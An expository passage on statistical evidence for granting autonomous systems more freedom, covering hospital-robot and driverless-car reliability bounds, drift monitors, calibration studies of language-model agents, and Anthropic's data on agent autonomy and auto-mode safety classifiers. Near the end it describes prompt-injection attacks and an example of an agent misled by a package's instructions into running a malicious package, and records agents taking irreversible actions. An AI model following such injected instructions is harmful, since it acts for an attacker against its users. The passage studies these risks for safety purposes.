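Suppose the porter watches 300 randomly chosen lobby crossings and the robot completes them all without trouble. The hospital then has to decide whether that is enough to stop watching, or to raise the robot's speed there. A higher speed needs its own trials, such as those from a staged release, and the hospital has to work out how many of those are enough.

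### The rule of three

The earlier figure of 2,995 error-free cases to support an error rate of 0.1% comes from a general rule. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np equals ln 20, or about 3, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 crossings without a failure, the bound is 1 in 100, which is far too high if a failure means an injury.

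After 300,000 trouble-free trips, which the fleet of three hundred robots would complete in 100 days, the bound falls to 1 in 100,000. But this bound applies only to the average across all the contexts the robots worked in. If the trips divide equally among ten contexts, each context has only 30,000, and the bound in each is 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident about all ten contexts at once, the hospitals can claim a bound of only about 1 in 5,700 for each.

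Rare contexts fare much worse:

| Share of trips in the context | Clean trips in the context | 95% upper bound on the failure rate there |
|---|---|---|
| All trips | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 63 in 100 |

Ordinary operation tests each context in proportion to how often it occurs, regardless of how dangerous it is. If a wet floor and a scratched scanner coincide on one trip in 100,000, the fleet would encounter the combination three times on average in those 100 days, with a 5% chance of never encountering it. Engineers can stage rare contexts, for example by wetting a closed corridor and running 3,000 trials with a foam obstacle, but only if somebody has thought of them.

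The rule also assumes that trials are independent. All the trips on a humid day share the same damp floors, so 3,000 trips that day amount to far fewer than 3,000 separate tests of how the robots behave in humid weather. For a hazard that depends on the day's weather, the record contains about 100 independent trials, which is too few to rule out the hazard arising on 3% of days.

### How far clean operation can go

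Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applies the same arithmetic to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do that. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

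Targets in aviation are stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take 114 years.

Fixing each fault as it appears does not avoid the need for long operation. Butler and Finelli looked at a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but at ten inputs a second it would take 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), this is because the faults that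 cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and removing them helps less. In the testing of one command and control system, total testing time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold.

Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula that looks forwards. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, then after t₀ hours without a failure the probability of another t hours without one is

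t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the next 1,000 have an even chance of being clean, and the next 100 have a 91% chance. The formula suggests widening a limit in small steps. For a 95% chance of completing the next stage without a failure, a hospital should keep that stage to at most a nineteenth of the clean record so far. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a more formal version, confidence bootstrapping, in which assessors base each stage of deployment on a cautious prediction for a limited period ahead.

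Designers can also require less reliability from the software, but separate safety mechanisms must then provide the rest of the protection. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 demands without a failure could demonstrate that rate.

### Combining a clean record with prior evidence

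The rule of three leaves out what engineers knew before the first trip. They may have verified the emergency brake, or run the robot through millions of simulated corridors. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with operating experience, but it normally needs a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When failures are rare or absent, the result depends heavily on that distribution, and few engineers could justify its every detail.

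Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version of Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, engineers state only their confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε, along with a lowest rate that is physically plausible. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits these statements and uses the one that leads to the least confidence. With no failures in n trials, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the rate p that the engineers want to rule out. The confidence that the true rate is at most p is then

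θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that the robots injure someone on no more than 1 trip in 1,000,000, and want to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. Their starting odds are 9 to 1, and they need 19 to 1. The chance of 83,000 trips without an injury is 92% at the lower rate and 44% at the higher one, so completing them multiplies the odds by about 2.1, just enough to reach 19 to 1.

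| Prior confidence in the one-in-a-million goal | Clean trips needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83,000 | 28 days |
| 50% | 327,000 | 109 days |
| 10% | 571,000 | 190 days |

The rule of three requires about 300,000 trips, so the conservative method can require either less or more evidence than the rule does. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues found that 69 million failure-free miles could be enough, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, if assessors were already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers. With 10% confidence, the requirement was 476 million.

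The saving depends on the prior confidence being justified. If the hospital's engineers say 90% when their evidence justifies 50%, the 83,000 trips justify only 68% confidence, not 95%. No amount of trouble-free operation can support a failure rate below the goal, because the engineers have stated no belief about lower rates. A single failure also greatly increases the amount of operation needed. In an example with one death, the conservative method required 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a prior that treats all rates as equally likely.

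The records also need enough detail to distinguish different kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervened unnecessarily twice and missed a danger twice. A cruder log would show only four failures, and they found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use it cautiously. To classify a case where the car brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in simulation.

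### Checking the error rate continuously

A hospital that has widened a limit will want to know quickly if the error rate rises. The monitors described earlier check one situation at a time, but detecting a rise requires evidence from many outcomes. An ordinary significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the hospital runs it once, on a number of cases fixed in advance. If staff repeat it after every delivery, chance will eventually produce a false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, repeated such a test after every new observation and got false alarms on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

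E-values avoid this problem. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) defines an e-value as a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing is wrong. An observer multiplies the e-values from successive observations. By Ville's inequality, if nothing is wrong, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often anyone checks. Raising an alarm when the product reaches 20 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

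The product behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Suppose the robot's normal error rate is 1% and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 3%. The hospital starts with an imaginary dollar. Each wrong delivery multiplies the money by 3 (3% divided by 1%), and each correct one multiplies it by about 0.98 (97% divided by 99%). At the normal error rate, the gains and losses balance on average. Three errors in a row would turn $1 into $27 and set off the alarm.

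*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) calculates the expected delay as ln(1/α) divided by the average growth per observation in the logarithm of the product. In its example, a false-alarm limit of 1% and a growth of 0.05 per observation give a delay of about 92 observations. If the hospital robot's error rate rises to 3% on the first day, the growth is 0.013 per delivery and the delay is about 230 deliveries.

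A long period of normal operation makes a later rise in errors slower to detect. After 1,000 ordinary deliveries, the dollar has typically shrunk to a hundredth of a cent, and detecting a rise would take about 930 deliveries. The hospital can instead split the dollar into a hundred one-cent bets that start on different dates. This keeps the 5% limit because, as *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains, the average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they depend on one another. A one-cent bet that starts when errors begin to rise reaches $20 after about 580 deliveries. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that the freedom to look at any time makes real changes harder to detect.

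### Monitoring without a known error rate

A conformal martingale applies the same betting idea when nobody knows the normal error rate or has the right answers. It ranks each new input or output by how strange it looks next to earlier ones. As in the conformal methods described earlier, if cases are exchangeable, each new one is equally likely to take any rank, so a bet that strange cases will become more common makes no money on average. After a shift, high ranks become more common and the bet starts to make money.

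The new cases also join the comparison pool. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) points out that this makes new cases gradually look typical, which weakens the evidence of a shift. One remedy is to compare every case with a fixed set of old records and subtract a penalty for the set's limited size. *WATCH* (2025) instead adapts to mild shifts and is designed to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts.

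These guarantees are less certain in practice. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested a conformal martingale as a monitor for a system that corrects forecasts while it runs, using five streams of real data, including weather, traffic and electricity. With a 5% limit on false alarms, at most about 7 of the 135 runs were expected to have one, but the monitor raised an alarm in all 135. On artificial scores that really were exchangeable, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

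Some of the real streams may have contained genuine shifts, but the monitor also raised alarms in all 60 runs when Han and Qu fed the complete system artificial data without drift. The system kept adjusting itself, so its errors were no longer exchangeable. The alarms also did damage because each one triggered a stronger correction. During a disturbance in the weather data, one forecasting model's squared error reached about twelve times its level without the monitor. Han and Qu recommend testing any such monitor on data without drift before relying on its guarantee. A hospital could do this by replaying deliveries from a period that staff have checked thoroughly.

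### Rare failures, local failures and late labels

In the delivery example, the alarm sounds after about seven errors. That number hardly changes when errors are rarer, but they take longer to accumulate. If the fleet's injury rate rises from 1 in 100,000 trips to 3 in 100,000, a bet of the same design needs about 231,000 trips to detect it. The whole fleet would take 77 days to make that many trips, and one robot would take 63 years. About seven people would be injured in the meantime. Continuous monitoring of injuries can therefore keep a bad limit from lasting for years, but it cannot prevent the first few injuries.

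Pooling data from every context shortens the wait only if the problem affects all of them. Li monitored the quality of a language-model product by having a cheap model grade every answer and a more expensive one grade a sample. In one experiment, quality fell slightly on a single topic. The pooled monitor never detected the drop, whether the expensive model graded 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers, but separate monitors for each topic did.

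A rising error rate may also come from the marker. To check for this, Li had the expensive model re-mark, at regular intervals, a fixed set of answers that people had already marked. The product cannot affect these answers, so any change in their marks must come from the marker. The method correctly identified the marker as the cause in all 60 runs where Li replaced the marking model with a newer version, and in 110 of 120 runs with stricter marking instructions.

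Late labels add to the delay. If the pharmacy discovers wrong deliveries only at a monthly stock check, a robot making ten trips a day can make mistakes for up to a month before the monitor receives a report of the first one. If staff check only one delivery in ten, it takes 2,300 trips to collect 230 checked deliveries.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a test for a rising error rate that works without labels, and reports that the test controls false alarms. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones, and on three tasks it outperformed monitors that used only labelled or only unlabelled cases. Using some labels seems safer for a robot, because monitors without labels easily miss confident mistakes.

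### Near misses as an earlier signal

Near misses are more common than injuries, so changes in their rate show up sooner. Suppose the robots brake within 20 centimetres of a person once in 1,000 trips. If that rate tripled, the fleet's monitor would need about 2,300 trips to detect it, which the fleet makes in less than a day.

Aviation uses many such measures, called safety performance indicators. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, define an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold and an exposure, such as no more than two backup failures in ten uses. Indicators can reveal what Denney and Pai call practical drift, in which staff relax one precaution after another to improve performance. Each change seems harmless because no accident follows, but the margin of safety shrinks.

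Counting near misses tightens the bound on the injury rate only if the hospital has learned from elsewhere, such as crash tests or an earlier fleet, how often near misses lead to injury. Suppose the robots have had 1,000 near misses and no injuries. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3 injuries per 1,000 near misses. At one near miss per 1,000 trips, that is 3 injuries per million trips. But the robots make a million trips in the time it takes to have 1,000 near misses, and a million trips without an injury give the same bound directly.

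That relationship can also change. A software update might make the robot brake more gently for trolleys but leave it unable to detect people on crutches. Recorded near misses would fall while the danger rose, because the robot can't record a near miss with someone it doesn't detect. Zhao and colleagues make a related argument about disengagements, when a driver takes over from a driverless car. They consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning tests but argue against basing safety decisions on it.

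### After an update or a move

Fleets rarely stay unchanged long enough to complete a long test. If the hospitals update the robots' software every month and restart the count each time, no version makes more than about 90,000 trips, and the best bound the rule of three can give is 1 in 30,000. Carrying the old count forward assumes that the update did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse the software might become. They also calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its projects, an observer with no prior knowledge should give the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). By that formula, after ten safe updates in a row, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next one is unsafe.

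Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to these cases. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million clean miles that were enough in their earlier example, and then receives an update or moves to another city. The further miles it needs depend on how confident the assessors are that the death rate will be no higher than before:

| Confidence that the change does no harm | Further clean miles needed |
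|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessors have a 1% doubt that the new city is as easy as the old one, the car needs to drive more than a quarter of the original test miles in the new city. If they are only 80% confident, it needs more miles than in the original test, because they began with a strong belief about the old city but can judge the new one only by comparison. Extra miles in the old city can even lower confidence in the new one, because an extremely good record there makes it more plausible that the old city was easier.

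Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the new context its own prior belief. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, and weather and traffic data make the assessors 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then counted as much as about 120 summer ones. The assessors' confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000 rose from 84% to 90% when those winter scenarios were added to 200 failure-free summer ones, and more winter driving would have raised it little further. The calculation assumes that the software stays the same, and extending it to cover updates is left to future work.

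Records are more useful after the robots move to a new site if each trip is labelled by context. Suppose 1% of the fleet's 300,000 clean trips were on wet floors, and a new hospital has wet floors on 20% of trips. With only 3,000 clean wet trips, the failure rate on wet floors could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, so the overall rate in the new hospital could be as high as 1 in 5,000, twenty times the old bound. From the labels, the operator also knows to collect more wet trips or keep the robots off wet floors.

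Evidence about a separate safety mechanism may still apply after an update to the rest of the system. If the monthly updates change the robot's route planning but not its emergency brake, the brake's record still counts. Zhao and colleagues caution that this is only an approximation, because new software makes different mistakes and so places different demands on the safety mechanism.

### Revising the safety argument

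Before a system enters service, engineers often write a safety case, a structured argument that its risk is acceptable, with evidence for each step. In dynamic assurance, they keep checking that argument against indicators measured during operation. Denney and Pai link each indicator to the claim it supports, so engineers can tell from a bad reading which part of the argument has weakened and how much the overall risk has grown.

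They illustrate this with invented figures for a taxiing aircraft guided by a neural network much like TaxiNet. A backup is supposed to disconnect the network if the centreline markings are hard to see.

1. Before deployment, the backup works in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. With the other precautions, this gives a probability of 1.6 in 100,000 that the aircraft will leave the side of the runway.
2. To use the runway more efficiently, the operators let the network stay connected for longer. The backup then fails to meet its original requirement in 4 of 10 uses.
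3. Combining the tests with the new data gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%. The engineers also raise their estimate of how often the markings are obscured from 5% to 6.7%.
4. The probability of leaving the runway rises to 2.4 in 100,000. This is about 1.5 times the original figure but still in the same risk category.
5. The operators then allow larger deviations from the centreline and later emergency braking. The probability reaches 24 in 100,000, which breaks the safety target even though no aircraft has left the runway.

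The step-by-step calculation detects a danger that an accident count would miss, but ten uses are very little evidence. A backup that still worked 75% of the time would fail four or more times in ten uses 22% of the time. It would exceed the indicator's threshold of two failures 47% of the time, raising an alarm even though the backup had not changed. Denney and Pai's prototype also passes only average values through the risk model, without their uncertainty, although they plan to add it. Until then, a change from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 is a reason to collect more data on the backup, but weak grounds for widening or narrowing the limit.

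## Do language-model agents know their own limits?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run programs, edit files and send messages as well as write text. Counting failures is a slow way to find its limits, especially because its tasks vary widely. A quicker way would be to ask the agent how likely it is to succeed at each task, and hand off the tasks it will probably fail. This works only if its predictions match its results.

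### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination measures whether an agent gives higher confidence to the tasks it solves than to the tasks it fails. Researchers usually report it as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

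Suppose an agent gives confidences of 90%, 80% and 60% to three tasks that it solves, and 70% and 50% to two that it fails. The success has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Calibration compares the confidences with the success rate. The average confidence is 70% and the agent solved 60% of the tasks, so it was overconfident by 10 percentage points.

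An agent's confidence can separate successes from failures well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. If an agent solves half of its tasks, and states 90% confidence on every success and 80% on every failure, its AUROC is 1 but it is overconfident by 35 points. If it states 50% on every task, it is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence can't help choose which tasks to hand over. Poor calibration is easier to repair. With enough records, engineers could learn that the first agent fails whenever it states 80%, but no correction can separate tasks to which an agent gives the same number.

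### Predictions before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first experiment, they warned each model that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake, then asked it to estimate its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model attempted the tasks separately. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve a task before making its prediction.

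Every model overestimated its success rate. Most distinguished their successes from their failures better than chance, but newer and larger models were not generally better at this. The Claude family was a partial exception, because its more capable models were less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC. Still, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

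The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. A model received nine contract offers one after another, each for a Python task. If it accepted, it gained $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one, and the results stayed in its context. The 512 trials covered every possible sequence of tasks that the models could solve and tasks that they could not, so half of the contracts overall were for solvable tasks. On average, a model would earn nothing by accepting every contract or declining every contract, and 50 cents per contract by accepting only those it could solve.

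Only some of the models learned. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many as before and roughly broke even. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved substantially, but the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models still predicted success on more than half of the tasks.

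The models that earned more had mainly become more cautious, and their ability to tell solvable contracts from unsolvable ones improved little or not at all. Caution alone can still raise earnings. Suppose a model accepts 90% of the solvable contracts and 80% of the unsolvable ones, and earns an average of 5 cents a contract. With a stricter threshold and the same modest discrimination, it might accept 59% and 41% and earn 9 cents. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' choices were approximately rational given their own estimates, so most of the losses came from errors in those estimates. The prompt had explained that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence, and a model without that advice might learn less.

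### Confidence during a task

In the third experiment, ten model configurations worked on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls on each problem, and after every call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The team expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned more about each problem.

Most models did not get better at judging their chances of success as they worked. All of the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, rose over the first few calls and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they eventually solved, but it also rose slowly on those they eventually failed. A rule that hands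 over the task when confidence drops would therefore miss many of these failures. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder problems. It used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions change about four files on average. One copy of a model attempted each task, and other copies estimated its chance of success before it started, at three points while it worked, and after it finished.

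| Model | Tasks solved | Average prediction after reviewing the solution | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished solution appears to have made the estimates slightly worse at distinguishing successes from failures, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. One possible reason is that a tidy solution raises confidence even when it is wrong. Before one task, the reviewing copy estimated a 45% chance of success because the task required an exact setting name that it could not look up. After reading a plausible solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

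Recalibration could make these averages match, but it would leave few tasks that an agent could safely take on alone. An AUROC of 0.62 is roughly what results when confidence on successes and confidence on failures form two equally wide bell curves with centres 0.43 standard deviations apart. If GPT-5.2-Codex's confidences followed that pattern and it acted only on the 10% of tasks it was most confident about, it would still fail nearly half of them.

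Estimates of success fell as the work went on. Claude Opus 4.5's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its true success rate. Barkan and colleagues saw estimates rise in the Sonnet models. The difference may come from the method, since here a second copy of the model judged the work under a prompt that told it to look for signs of confusion. Neither the rise nor the fall was a reliable warning of failure. For all three models here, estimates fell by nearly the same amount on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed.

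Prompting the agents to search for bugs reduced their overconfidence. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success across bands of confidence. It fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The search cost 52 cents a task, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered confidence almost equally on good and bad solutions, and rescaling the ordinary estimates instead cut the error to 0.01. For the other two models, confidence fell more on bad solutions than on good ones, but this difference too could be due to chance.

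Combining different models didn't solve the problem either because, as with the ensembles described earlier, agreement didn't indicate accuracy. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Choosing whether to act

An agent also has to decide whether it is confident enough to act. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this in eight models from the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The models predicted hotel cancellations, loan approvals, whether readers would find a comment toxic, which of two films a viewer would prefer, and people's answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. In most tests the prompt included an accuracy figure, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above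 700 had received loans. Supplying this figure separated the models' willingness to act from their beliefs about their own ability.

The team estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half of the time. Under the cost rule, a threshold of p* is right when a mistake is 1/(1 − p*) times as bad as asking. GPT-5-mini's threshold of 53% suits mistakes that are about twice as bad as asking, and GPT-5-nano's 91% suits mistakes that are about 11 times as bad. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B tended to escalate even when the stated accuracy was close to 100%. The prompts in this test didn't specify how bad a mistake was compared with asking, so a company that replaced one of these models with another could make a several-fold change to its handover policy without anyone deciding to.

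Next, the team set the penalty for a mistake at four times the penalty for escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The team then counted how often two of the models made the right choice.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the costs in the prompt | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
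| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Further training was more effective. The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting, and compare it with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly almost 100% of the time, including on the film task, which the training had left out. When the team removed the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84%. The model had learned to use an estimate of its own reliability but not to form one, so it made up a figure and reasoned from that.

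The models estimated their own accuracy poorly. Without the accuracy figure, they were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. The accuracy implied by GPT-5-mini's escalation rate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high, depending on the condition. These errors cancelled out, so the average implied accuracy was 80%, close to the true 78%.

### Small models and trained confidence

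A robot or a phone may have to run a small model, since a large one needs more computing power or a network connection. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models that anyone can download, on tasks that agents do by typing commands. On the easier of two benchmarks, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points.

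The gap comes mostly from performance. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 solved 73% of tasks at the first attempt and Qwen3.5-9B solved 42%, but their implied predictions were similar, at about 86% and 80%. On one task both predicted an 88% chance of success, but in 32 attempts GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. The small models were also worse at recognising their own mistakes. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful when only one was. A plan in which a small model does the easy tasks and passes hard ones to a larger model therefore relies on the small model to recognise which tasks are too hard for it, which it does badly.

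Training can improve a small model's predictions to some extent. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to give a confidence with every action in text-based games and a simulated shop. Part of its reward was

1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the whole attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. An honest estimate earns the most on average. If the true chance of success is 20%, a confidence of 20% earns 0.84 and a confidence of 90% earns 0.35.

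On recorded attempts, the AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 across environments. Much of this gain reflected how far the attempt had gone. In two of the three environments, a formula using only the number of steps taken and the output length had an AUROC at least as high as the trained confidence. Some of the gain remained after Hathidara controlled for both.

In live play in one game, which simulates household chores, training reduced the agent's calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. This overstates the improvement, because only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so a model could score well by always stating a 6% chance of success. The AUROC over the first three steps, which measures how well the agent's estimates separate successes from failures, is more informative. It rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The trained agent could tell sooner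 which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was no better at telling whether a particular attempt was going wrong, although training in a second game produced some improvement early in an attempt. Such an agent might turn down unsuitable tasks but would still need an outside monitor once it started one.

### Newer models

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the finding that every model is overconfident about its tasks may no longer hold for all models. The most recent result for a strong model is from October 2026, when Suvarna and colleagues reported that GLM-5.2 was still overconfident by 13 to 15 points.

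Greater capability alone may not fix overconfidence. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Anyone who wants to use a new model's confidence to decide when it acts alone would first need to test whether that confidence is accurate on the work the model will do.

### How much freedom people give agents

In practice, users and product settings determine most of an agent's limits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code required approval for every file change and command by default, though users could turn this off (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*).

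New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is one continuous stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but it could also be that experienced users set harder tasks, which need more correction, or that people who found the agent unreliable gave up long before their 750th session.

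The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign of some calibration, but notes that the agent may stop at the wrong moments. Its reasons for stopping are only loosely related to its chance of failing. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and because it lacked a password or other access in 12%.

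Anthropic also studied 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each action had the same independent chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. Claude classified each action without seeing the customer's wider system or how several actions might combine.

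### Could agents safely have more autonomy?

Anthropic concluded, for three main reasons, that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. First, the 99.9th-percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. It grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that the existing models had capacity to spare. Second, among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session. Third, the evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

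The METR estimate is for a success rate of 50%. By the cost rule, an agent with an even chance of failure should act alone only if asking is at least half as bad as a mistake. Anthropic cautions that the estimate measures how long a person would need, not how long an agent runs, and comes from tests without real consequences. The growth in turn length shows how long users let agents work, which could reflect earned trust, habit or more ambitious projects. The staff figures are the strongest evidence of the three because they include results. But Claude did the grading, and a higher success rate is weak evidence about rare and serious accidents.

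The inference also assumes that people who grant more freedom still supervise effectively. Later evidence from the same company casts doubt on how well they supervised in the first place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests.

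Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed, or 5%, which is well below their overall rate, so having a person check as well would have added very little. These commands seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

These figures partly support the inference after all. If approving each command protects so little, replacing that check with a better one can make an agent both freer and safer. The figures don't support removing checks altogether. The controlled study also counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks safe ones.

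Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

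A separate test measured resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate for attacks of that kind is about 0.4%. But the 720 attacks were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and if each scenario counts only once, the bound is about 4%. Neither bound covers new types of attack.

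In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he notes that 11% of dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation. He gives the example of an agent following a software package's instructions to run a second, malicious package as a routine step before testing. Because the command would look ordinary, he doubts that any classifier could catch it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

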